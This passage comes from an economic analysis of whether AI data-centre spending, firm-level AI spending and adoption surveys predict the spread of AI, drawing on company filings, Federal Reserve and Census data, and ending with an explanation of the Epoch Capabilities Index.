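| Forecast for 2026 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Included for some companies | $720–740 billion |

The first figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, which also gives it as 1.31% of US GDP. The others come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. Dividing the 2026 forecast by the 2025 total would not give a reliable growth rate, because the two figures cover different numbers of companies (five and four) and treat leases differently. Fitzgerald's own comparison, which is more reliable, shows that the four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

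Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase, so its full value counts as capital spending when the lease starts. Microsoft's capital spending for the quarter was $45.2 billion including finance leases, but it paid only $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment.

Fitzgerald also tracks how the companies' forecasts for 2026 changed during the year.

| Company | Forecast in October | Rise since January, from the middle of each range |
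|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Under $30 billion (Fitzgerald estimated the January figure) |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $20 billion |
| Amazon | $220 billion | $20 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $15 billion |

### Why Microsoft's forecast fell

Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast twice in 2026, and neither cut is good evidence of weaker demand. The July cut was an accounting change, in which Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's assumed life instead of all of it, so more of the company's future leases will count as rent rather than capital spending. The change lowered the forecast to about $175 billion but left the underlying plans the same. Analysts then cut their estimates of Microsoft's capital spending by 6.9% while raising their forecasts for its cloud revenue, according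 to S&P Global (2026).

The October cut, to about $170 billion, came from late deliveries. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that capacity expected from outside suppliers was delayed until the first half of 2027. She also said that demand still exceeded supply, though a finance chief has an incentive to say so. Better evidence of demand is that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%, and that the company forecast growth of 49% to 50% for the next quarter. However, new business orders fell by 12%, which Microsoft attributed to some very large Azure orders a year earlier.

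Suppliers' results fit the explanation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN, which rents out AI computing, had moved a revenue target into 2027. In an earlier case, Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave, a similar company, cut its 2025 spending forecast from at least $20 billion to at most $14 billion amid a delivery delay, but expected to more than double its spending in 2026.

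If Microsoft's explanation is right, the missing spending should appear by June 2027. EconoTimes cites reports that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud suppliers. If it drops some of those contracts instead of waiting for them, some of the delayed spending will have been cut.

### Commitments beyond the current year

The purchase commitments in company filings are harder to back out of than a spending forecast. According to Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, they stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, and Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count them differently.

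Several organisations have added up such promises, usually together with leases that have not started.

| Who counted | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leung, July 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | $1.65 trillion, then $2.14 trillion |
| *Wall Street Journal*, August 2026 | Those five, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX | About $3 trillion |
| Moody's, September 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | About $2.8 trillion |
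| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Seven companies | $3 trillion |

Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, found that the first total was about half leases and half purchase and construction contracts. That total rose by almost $500 billion when one company, Alphabet, published its next accounts. The other counts come from 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元"隐藏账单"* (2026), All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). Moody's put the equivalent total for 2023 at $350 billion, so commitments have grown about eightfold in three years.

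The $3 trillion is not comparable with one year's capital spending, because some payments are due within a year and others over as long as 30 years. The nine-company count probably includes some hardware twice, since Microsoft promises to buy chips from Nvidia and Nvidia promises to buy parts for the same chips. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments covers energy and goods for sale as well as its own data centres.

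Even so, the commitments are stronger evidence than the annual forecasts. They show that the builders expect to need far more computing for years, and that changing their minds would be expensive.

### Four companies behind the national figures

*Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026), a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, measures how positively US listed companies talked about AI on earnings calls. Each call's score is the number of positive words in its sentences about AI minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of sentences in the call. A company counted as AI-positive if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average since 2012. By the third quarter of 2025, almost 25% of companies were AI-positive.

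Kalyani and Li estimate that AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to the growth of capital spending in 2025, of which the largest 1% of companies by assets contributed 10. For research spending, the largest contributed 7 points out of 8. Most of this came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Investment by companies that were not AI-positive shrank slightly. Kalyani and Li conclude that the growth came entirely from the largest AI-positive companies, which slightly overstates their figures, because smaller AI-positive companies contributed about one point in each category.

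The letter shows that a national figure for AI investment largely reflects the decisions of four companies' boards, so one company can change the total substantially. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four spent about $38 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Amazon accounted for about $24 billion of that increase. The letter doesn't show that optimism caused the spending, because companies that sell AI computing have a strong incentive to praise AI on a call with investors.

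The four companies also do not make their decisions independently. They compete for the same customers, buy many of the same chips and study each other's results, so their errors are less likely to cancel out than those of the many firms in the old surveys of investment plans.

The concentration of spending also obscures who is using AI. Kalyani and Li found that smaller AI-positive companies had barely raised their own investment, apparently because they rent computing from the giants. A hospital and a games studio that start using AI both add to demand for Amazon's servers, but Amazon's capital spending doesn't show where that demand came from.

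### Did earlier spending predict later revenue?

The spending of 2023 and 2024 is old enough to check against what followed. The 2023 figures gave no sign of the coming surge. Kalyani and Li found that investment by AI-positive companies grew more slowly than other companies' that year and overtook it only afterwards, so the surge became visible more than a year after ChatGPT's release. It was clear by 2024, when the large US cloud companies spent an estimated $235 billion, according to CoBank's *Why the AI capex cycle may just be beginning*.

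If the builders were right about demand, their cloud revenue should have grown faster in 2025 and 2026.

| Growth on a year earlier | July–Sept 2024 | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 33% | 40% | 43% | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 35% | 34% | 82% | Over 100% |

The 2025 figures are from Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure sees 40% revenue growth in Q1* and Moomoo. The 2026 figures for Google Cloud are from Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The 2024 surge counts as one hit and one miss over a one-year window, because Google Cloud grew no faster in 2025 than it had before, and as two hits over a two-year window.

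Anthropic's revenue rose even faster, reaching $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). This is useful evidence because Anthropic mostly sells AI, whereas Azure and Google Cloud also sell ordinary storage and databases. But it is not independent of the cloud companies' revenue, because Anthropic rents computing from them and some of its costs are their revenue.

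The companies that built data centres in 2024 were therefore right that customers would pay for much more computing. A forecast that cloud revenue would keep growing at its 2024 rate would have been far too low for Google by 2026. However, this is one success by a few connected companies, so it cannot show how often such investment is a false alarm.

A more basic reason for caution is that the link between spending and revenue depends on a shortage of capacity. While customers are waiting for capacity, a cloud company can raise its revenue almost whenever it switches on more servers, so spending is bound to lead revenue. Once supply catches up with demand, spending will stop predicting revenue, just when a forecaster most needs a warning. The good record of 2024 to 2026 does not show when that will happen.

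### Would they spend this much anyway?

Fear of falling behind could lead a company to build data centres even if it doubted that AI would be profitable. Suppose a data-centre programme costs $100 billion and is worthless if AI disappoints, but if AI succeeds, it protects existing business worth $400 billion that a rival would otherwise take. The company should build if it puts the chance of success above 25% (100 / 400), so it could spend heavily while believing that AI will probably disappoint. Uncertainty gave the insurer in the call-centre example a reason to wait, but this company risks losing existing business if it waits.

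The main reply is that the builders are also short of capacity today. Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft was behind and needed to spend, and she most likely meant behind on its customers' orders. Fear of rivals may better explain spending on training, which comes before any customer has ordered anything.

A second objection is that suppliers are paying for some of the demand. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on that company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue although no outside customer has bought anything. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which are large customers. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses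 the capacity. Other suppliers support their customers less directly. Wallstreetcn's summary of a Morgan Stanley report says that the chipmaker Nvidia had promised to spend $27 billion on cloud services from companies that buy its chips. Google had guaranteed about $17 billion of leases at data centres that bitcoin-mining companies were developing.

Such arrangements affect future orders more than current sales. Microsoft said that customers other than the developers of leading AI models provided nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026. The Anthropic contract is worth about $1.7 billion a quarter, less than 3% of Microsoft's cloud revenue. But Microsoft's backlog of signed orders, $678 billion in June, had grown by 84% in a year, and by only 25% excluding OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion of the backlog, or about a third. An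 analyst should separately count orders from companies in which the supplier has a stake, and give them less weight.

Borrowing is a third concern. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) notes that infrastructure costs are pushing some of Microsoft's rivals towards the capital markets.

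Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how the borrowing can work. According to 金融界, a joint venture mostly owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta will rent the site from 2029, for four years at first, and may stay for up to 20. If it leaves early, it may have to compensate the bondholders. The bondholders are therefore relying on Meta's ability to pay as much as on demand for AI, so their willingness to lend is only weak independent evidence of that demand. A builder that depends on lenders might also cut spending because credit has become expensive, even while its customers are still waiting for servers, so a cut does not necessarily mean that demand has fallen.

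AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst trading day ever, in the same week the company reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5%, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

A share price depends on the profits investors expect, which can fall while the use of a technology rises. Chittum reports that growth in Alphabet's search revenue had slowed to 12% and that investors feared AI would hurt the search business. Alphabet both builds AI and is exposed to it, so its shares may have fallen partly because investors thought AI was spreading. The sell-off could still reduce investment by making money harder to raise. The companies issued their latest forecasts, including promises to spend more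 in 2027, before 5 November, so their next results, due from late January, will show whether they have kept those plans.

### Does AI spending displace other investment?

Information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction made up a third of US business investment in the third quarter of 2025, which Kalyani and Li say was the highest share since 1947. AI spending could raise this share without reducing other investment. It displaces other investment only if AI builders take resources that other firms would have used, such as memory chips, electricity, construction workers or credit.

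Memory chips are the best-documented case. Soto and colleagues describe memory as an increasingly binding constraint on AI, and note that Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type. The research firm IDC estimates that AI takes about half of available memory capacity and expects shipments of personal computers to fall by about 14% in 2026, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Fewer sales at higher prices are consistent with displacement, since prices should have fallen if firms had merely lost interest in computers.

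Microsoft's revenue from Windows on new computers fell by 27% in the third quarter of 2026, and memory prices seem to be only part of the reason. In July the company had warned that expensive components were raising the price of computers. In October it also attributed the fall to computer makers using up their stocks and to the comparison with 2025, when many customers replaced their machines because support for Windows 10 was ending.

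Evidence of displacement in the wider economy is weaker. Kalyani and Li found that investment by companies that were not AI-positive had shrunk slightly since the first quarter of 2024. Memory prices can't have started that decline, because they surged only in late 2025. High interest rates explain it at least as well as displacement does. To tell the two apart, an analyst could compare spending on memory-heavy equipment, such as hospital servers, with spending on equipment that contains hardly any memory, such as forklifts. Displacement through memory prices should mainly reduce spending on the servers, while high interest rates should reduce spending on both.

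The shortage also distorts two investment signals. Microsoft says its capital spending includes higher memory and storage costs, so some of the growth in builders' spending reflects higher prices rather than more computing power. An ordinary firm that delays buying 500 laptops because of their price can also look like one that expects AI to replace 500 staff.

### Which claims about diffusion the spending supports

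| Claim | Support from data-centre spending |
|---|---|
| A few large companies expect demand for computing to grow fast | Strong, because they have signed long contracts |
| Much more computing will be available in 2027 and 2028 | Strong, if power and equipment arrive on time |
| Customers will use AI much more in total | Moderate, given one success since 2024 |
| AI will spread to many more firms | Weak |
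| AI will raise output or replace workers | None by itself |

The fourth claim is weak because existing users can use a lot of new computing capacity. A software company whose AI agents run all night may need more servers than thousands of firms that use a chatbot occasionally. While builders' spending rose sharply, the share of US firms using AI rose only from about 18% at the end of 2025, by the Federal Reserve's average, to 19.8% in early May 2026.

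A fall in spending would be just as hard to interpret. Soto and colleagues list three possible causes: the builders have met demand, they expect lower returns, or money has become harder to raise. Accounting changes and late deliveries can also cause a fall, as Microsoft's two cuts showed. A cut by one company should therefore barely change a forecast of diffusion. If three of the four companies cut their plans while cloud growth slowed and the price of renting AI chips fell, weak demand would be the most likely explanation.

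## Reading the spending of firms that use AI

Data-centre spending shows what a few large companies expect of AI. It is hard to tell from ordinary firms' spending how many of them use AI, and how heavily, because most rent it from a supplier. Adopting it therefore raises their operating spending, which they seldom break down in public, and may leave their capital spending unchanged.

### How firms can adopt AI without changing their capital spending

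Suppose a retailer, an insurer and a bank each spend $8 million a year on capital and start using AI to answer customers' emails. The retailer rents the AI for $1 million a year, and its capital spending stays at $8 million. The insurer also rents, and cancels $500,000 of servers it had planned to buy, so its capital spending falls to $7.5 million. The bank buys $500,000 of servers to run the AI itself, which raises its capital spending to $8.5 million. All three have adopted AI, but their average capital spending is still $8 million. Cloud computing likewise made firms' use of computers harder to see in their capital spending.

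Finance chiefs' survey answers suggest that renting is the most common choice. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US executives, most of them finance chiefs, between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these executives, 183 answered a follow-up question about how their firms would divide their AI spending in 2026.

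| Type of AI spending | Firms with at least 500 employees | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, services and training | 55% | 64% |
| Developing their own systems | 31% | 24% |
| Hardware | 13% | 7% |

Even if firms recorded all their hardware and development costs as assets, only 44% of large firms' AI spending and 31% of smaller firms' would appear as capital spending.

The same survey suggests that extra capital has contributed little to AI's benefits so far. Baslandze and colleagues calculated AI's effect on revenue per worker from the executives' estimates of how it had changed their firms' revenue, staff numbers and assets. Only about 15% of the gain came from more capital per worker. In the information technology boom of the 1990s, new equipment and software contributed about as much as all other improvements in productivity. Alan Greenspan could learn something about that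 boom from firms' computer purchases, but an economist relying on equipment purchases today would miss most of firms' AI use.

### Capital spending and AI use in the S&P 500

The most direct test is *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers 510 large US companies from 2016 to 2025. The researchers extracted every paragraph containing an AI-related term from the annual reports that companies must file with the US financial regulator. They then had a language model score each company's adoption in each year from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to the business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results from it.

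Yu and colleagues found that capital spending, as a share of revenue, did not clearly rise or fall with the adoption score. The table gives their estimates for companies outside the technology sector, adjusted for lasting differences between companies and for events that affected all companies in a given year. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

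| Adoption score | Capital spending compared with score 1, in percentage points of revenue | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2: exploring AI | +0.2 | −0.8 to +1.2 |
| 3: AI in some products or processes | +0.3 | −0.5 to +1.1 |
| 4: AI in production | −0.6 | −2.2 to +1.0 |
| 5: AI central to the business | −1.5 | −3.9 to +0.9 |

These results make a large increase unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one, because the typical company in the sample spent only about 4% of its revenue on capital, and one more percentage point would raise that spending by about a quarter. A simple comparison that ignores differences between companies would have been misleading. It shows companies with scores of 2 to 4 spending two to three percentage points less of their revenue on capital than those with a score of 1, probably because oil companies and utilities spend heavily on capital and have adopted little AI.

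The adoption scores have some support from other data. Across industries, they correlated at 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use and at 0.87 with 2025 payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. But a company that uses AI heavily in its back office and doesn't mention it in its annual report would score 1.

The study also doesn't test whether capital spending is a leading indicator. It compares adoption with spending in the same year, and a further check uses the previous year's adoption to explain this year's spending. An analyst looking for early signs would need to know whether this year's spending predicts next year's adoption.

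Profit margins may be a better sign of AI use than capital spending, since firms deduct the cost of rented AI from profit immediately. Outside technology, companies with a score of 3 had profit margins about 2.7 percentage points lower than those with a score of 1, while companies with a score of 5 had margins 12.6 points higher. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a J-curve, in which a firm pays for AI before it benefits. However, the lower margins at score 3 are no longer statistically significant after allowing for each sector's good and bad years, and the figure for score 5 comes from only 19 observations. Profitable companies may also be more ready to adopt AI. A fall in margins has too many other possible causes to be a reliable sign of AI adoption by itself.

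### What ChatGPT's corporate customers had invested in before

Earlier spending on staff, research and software seems to be a better indicator of which companies adopt AI than spending on buildings and machines. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared 417 US public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with 11,784 that had not. All the researchers work for OpenAI or were paid by it for the study.

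They estimated each company's accumulated spending per employee by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in three categories: selling, general and administrative expenses; research and development; and software. The first category includes marketing and office salaries, and economists use it as a rough measure of investment in organisation. They added up past years' expenses in this category and reduced the total by 20% a year, assuming that the benefits fade. They did the same for research and development at a rate of 15%, and took the value of software directly from company accounts.

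| Company had twice as much per employee in 2021 | Change in the chance of adopting in a given year | Excluding technology and research-heavy sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, general and administrative | +1.4 points | +0.7 points, not significant |
| Research and development | +0.3 points | +0.2 points |
| Software recorded as an asset | +0.6 points | +0.4 points, not significant |

The effects look small partly because adopters made up only 3.4% of the companies in the study. The data include only a random sample of OpenAI's customers, to protect commercial information, so the true share of adopters is higher and the differences in percentage points are probably larger. Property, plant and equipment per employee was mostly negatively related to adoption, but this relationship disappeared when companies were compared within narrower industries.

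Chatterji and colleagues suggest that past spending on organisation and research helps a company find uses for AI and fit it into its work. A simpler explanation is that companies with high administrative expenses employ more people who write emails and reports, which ChatGPT does well. Either way, the spending helps to identify which companies will adopt AI, but not when. A company's accumulated administrative spending changes slowly, and would have looked much the same in 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

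Even a complete count of firms using AI would miss much of the growth in use, because firms that have already adopted it go on to use it more. The amount of text and code that ChatGPT Enterprise produced for its customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Roughly half of that increase came from companies that were already customers in June 2025, for which the amount grew about fourfold.

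### How much firms say they spend

Most firms still spend very little on AI. In the finance chiefs' survey, the median firm had revenue of $46 million and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. The median was $300,000 for firms with at least 500 employees and $12,500 for smaller ones. The mean was $8.3 million because a few firms planned to spend far more than the rest.

In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap from an Atlanta Fed survey. In March 2026 they asked executives for their firm's total AI spending, including subscriptions, hardware, training and technical support. This definition covers both capital and operating spending, so it suits rented AI better than anything in company accounts.

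| AI spending per employee | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, giving larger firms more weight | $1,358 | $2,068 |
| Manufacturing | $672 | Nearly $900 |
| Professional and business services | About $2,000 | $3,470 |
| Lower-spending half of firms | | At most $200 |
| Top tenth of firms | | At least $2,800 |

Average AI spending per employee depends heavily on a few firms. Barrero and colleagues capped the most extreme answers, and without the cap the 2026 average would be $3,108. They multiplied the capped average by the number of private-sector employees to estimate that US firms will spend about $280 billion on AI in 2026. The uncapped average would give about $420 billion. A forecaster who used either total to measure diffusion would mostly be measuring the plans of the biggest spenders.

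A firm that spends $200 per employee on AI may still have many users. If a chatbot subscription costs $25 a month, or $300 a year, that is enough to buy one for two-thirds of the staff. Firms that build AI into their own systems can spend many times as much without having more users. Comparisons over time also need to account for prices, because if the price of using a model halves and a firm doubles its use, its bill stays the same.

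The finance chiefs' survey also shows how changing a question can exaggerate growth. About 59% of firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. But the 2025 figure counts firms that said they had invested, while the 2026 figure counts every firm that expected to spend more than nothing. An office that buys one $20 subscription each year might answer no for 2025 and still count as an investor for 2026. Some of the growth is probably real, since the Atlanta Fed survey also found that firms planned to spend more.

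### More abandoned pilots and more AI in use

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports two findings that seem to contradict each other. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into regular use rose from 17% to 42% in a year. Over the same year, among companies investing in AI, the share using generative AI throughout the organisation rose from 13% to 27%, and the share using it in particular departments or projects rose from 28% to 33%.

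Both figures can be true because the 42% depends on the proportion of pilots that fail, while the 27% depends on whether at least some AI has reached the whole organisation. Suppose an insurer tried four AI projects in 2023, dropped one and kept three. In 2024 it tried 20, dropped 12 and kept eight, including a chatbot for all its staff. The share it abandoned rose from 25% to 60%, which puts it among the companies that abandoned most of their projects. But it also more than doubled the number it put into use and began using AI throughout the organisation.

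The two groups may also consist of different companies, since 42% and 27% add up to only 69%. Some companies could have failed repeatedly while others succeeded. The published totals do not show how much the groups overlap.

The rise from 17% to 42% in the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects probably overstates how much companies changed. A company is counted once it drops more than half of its projects, so the share would jump if many companies went from dropping 45% to dropping 55%. In the later survey, the average company dropped 46% of its pilots, so a modest change could have pushed many companies past the cutoff.

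Some of the disappointment with generative AI was real. The share of organisations reporting that it had helped with revenue growth fell from 81% to 76%, and the share reporting that it had helped manage costs fell from 79% to 74%. Nearly half said it had not had a strong positive effect on any of their main objectives. Yet companies were adopting it faster than planned. By late 2024, 60% had put it into use, though a year earlier only 47% had expected to.

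Counts of cancelled pilots are a poor signal of diffusion. A pilot is easy to stop, so cancelling one is weaker evidence of a firm's expectations than abandoning a system that staff rely on. The count also rises with the number of experiments, which tends to be highest when interest in AI is growing. And a firm may cancel a system it was building because it can now buy a better one. Meta's decision to drop its second round of job cuts is much stronger evidence of disappointment than a failed pilot, because the planned cuts depended on AI already in wide use.

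S&P Global collected the answers behind the 42% in October and November 2024, and those behind the 17% a year earlier. The 42% therefore reflects firms' experience with much weaker systems than those available in 2026. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) discusses a later edition of the survey, in which use had grown substantially but many projects remained in limited deployment. A better record of progress would show whether each project moved from trial to regular use and whether the firm was still using it a year later.

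### Did adoption fall in late 2025?

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million so that each business gets it every 12 weeks. About 20,000 businesses answered each time in late 2025, and 10% to 11% of those did not know whether they used AI (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

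When the Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in the past two weeks to produce goods or services (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau chose that wording to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, but the wording also left out firms that used AI only for work like accounting or marketing. That is why the reported share jumped after the Bureau reworded the question in November 2025.

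Shortly before the change, some observers concluded that adoption had started to fall. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reports that AI use among firms with more than 250 employees dropped from almost 14% to 12% over the summer of 2025. One finance professor responded that trillions of dollars of AI investment should probably be reconsidered.

In November, The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* estimated that the share had also dropped by a percentage point, to 11%, when larger employers were given more weight. It also cited a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September, and figures from Ramp that had levelled off after reaching 40% early in the year. The Economist suggested several explanations, including economic uncertainty and disappointing results, and noted that the spread of home computers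 had also slowed for a while in the late 1980s.

Later figures contradict the idea of a lasting decline.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses, Census Bureau | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (September–October 2026) |
| Firms with at least 250 employees, Census Bureau | About 35% (March 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) |
| Ramp's customers paying for AI | About 40% (early 2025) | Over 50% (September 2026) |

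The later figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Willison's 40.7% is an average of six surveys, while the March figure comes from a single survey, so the exact size of that increase is uncertain.

The drop among large firms may have been mostly chance. Only about 2.2% of the responses, or roughly 440 per survey, came from these firms, so a result of 13% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Even between two six-survey averages, a change would have a margin of error of just under two points, about the size of the reported drop. Measuring from the highest point on a chart will also nearly always show a fall.

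Large firms' use of AI may still have paused briefly in the summer of 2025. The Bureau stopped asking the old question that autumn, so nobody can check whether use recovered by that definition. But a pause would have been a bad reason to forecast lower AI investment or weaker demand, since cloud revenue growth sped up over the following year.

The Bureau may have to change its survey question again. Willison found that the survey has been complicated by a presidential order from September 2026 that promotes the term "super intelligence" for AI. If the Bureau asked firms whether they used super intelligence, fewer might say yes, and an analyst could again mistake a change in wording for a change in use.

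### Why other surveys give such different answers

At the end of 2025, estimates of AI use in the US ranged from 18% to 78%. Allen compares three surveys: the Census Bureau's, a survey of individual workers, and the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a version of the Bureau's figure that gives more weight to larger employers.

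| Survey | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employees | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Workers | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| Executives, weighted by employees | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Executives, weighted by employees | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

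Much of the gap comes from how the surveys count small firms. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. Counting workers instead of firms therefore raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, even with the same survey responses.

Weighting can't explain the rest of the gap, from 32% to 78%. Allen suggests executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel pressure to say they use it. Firms answering the Census survey may also still think the question refers only to substantial use.

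For a forecast, the change in one survey's results over time is more useful than the level in any survey, as long as the wording stays the same. Ramp's data have an advantage for measuring rented AI because they record payments and don't depend on anyone's memory or understanding of a question. But they cover only Ramp's customers, which may adopt new technology faster than other businesses.

AI use is widespread but often light. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40%. The most common answer in the executives' survey was up to an hour of use a week.

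Firms' expectations have predicted their use of AI six months later reasonably well. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the share of businesses expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later. The average error was within two percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, but businesses were too optimistic at first and then too cautious. According to TechInformed, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%; in late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were.

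### Which spending decisions are worth watching

The most informative decisions are to stop paying for the old way of working or to pay to change it. An AI subscription is less informative because it is easy to cancel and may add to existing work without replacing any of it. No published study appears to have measured how well the decisions below predict diffusion, so the case for them rests on how much they cost a firm and how directly they involve the work.

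| Decision | What it may show | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling software seats (licences for one user each) | Fewer people do the work that the software supports | Layoffs, a change of supplier, or seats that nobody used |
| Not renewing an outsourcing contract | AI has taken over the contractor's work | The firm has hired its own staff or a cheaper contractor |
| Retraining staff for particular tasks | The firm expects AI to change those tasks soon | A short course that the firm gives everyone |
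| Redesigning a process around AI | The firm depends on AI for regular work | A reorganisation that would have happened anyway |

The meaning of a cancelled seat depends on the software. Suppose an insurer pays for 500 seats of the program its staff use to record customers' calls. If it renews only 350 while the number of calls stays the same and AI answers a growing share, AI has probably replaced some of the work. If it cancels 150 seats of an AI assistant, it may be disappointed with AI or have found a better assistant.

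Outsourcing contracts are useful because they have end dates. A firm can put off building a call centre for years without saying why, but when a contract expires it has to renew, renegotiate or leave. An analyst could list every large call-centre contract due to end in 2027 and later count the renewals and exits. The count would still miss AI use in some renewals, because the contractor may have started using AI to answer the calls. A much lower price per call would suggest this.

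Retraining may be an earlier sign, since firms often train staff before they rely on a new system. In the finance chiefs' survey, 36% of the firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 said their workforce was not ready to use it, so spending on training would remove one of the main obstacles. If an insurer gives its claims handlers ten days of training on a system it has already chosen, that is much better evidence that it will rely on AI than an hour's introduction to chatbots for all staff.

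Process redesign is the hardest of the four to reverse and probably the most closely connected to impact. Factories, similarly, gained most from electricity after they rearranged their machines. An insurer might have AI draft the decision on every claim and have staff review only claims above $5,000. Once the insurer has rewritten its procedures, moved its staff and shut down the old system, going back would be slow and expensive.

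Outsiders can seldom see these decisions in a firm's accounts, and may have to look at its suppliers instead. Listed outsourcing companies report their revenue and sometimes the loss of a large client, and software companies often report how many customers renew. For the wider economy, the Census Bureau has added questions to its AI survey about training, workflow changes and new technology investments. If it repeats them in the same words, analysts can check whether industries that retrained staff or redesigned their work one year used more AI the next.

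## Testing investment signals against benchmarks

Benchmark scores appear within days of a model's release and are free to follow, but the most revealing investment decisions are hard for outsiders to see. Collecting investment signals is therefore worthwhile only if they make forecasts more accurate than benchmark scores alone do. To test this, an analyst can choose several kinds of work, set the rules in advance, and compare when each signal appeared with when people started using AI for that work.

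### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks make rival systems easy to compare and can reveal an ability long before any firm has paid for it. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that models tend to reach top scores on a benchmark within one to three years, after which the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Many models have taken several of the same tests. If models that do well on test A mostly fail test B, then B is harder, and a model that has taken only B can share a scale with one that has taken only A. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, estimates the score a model should get from this formula:

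expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a rise in capability from 169 to 174 lifts the expected score from 87% to 92% on a test with a difficulty of 150, and from 35% to 48% on a test with a difficulty of 175.

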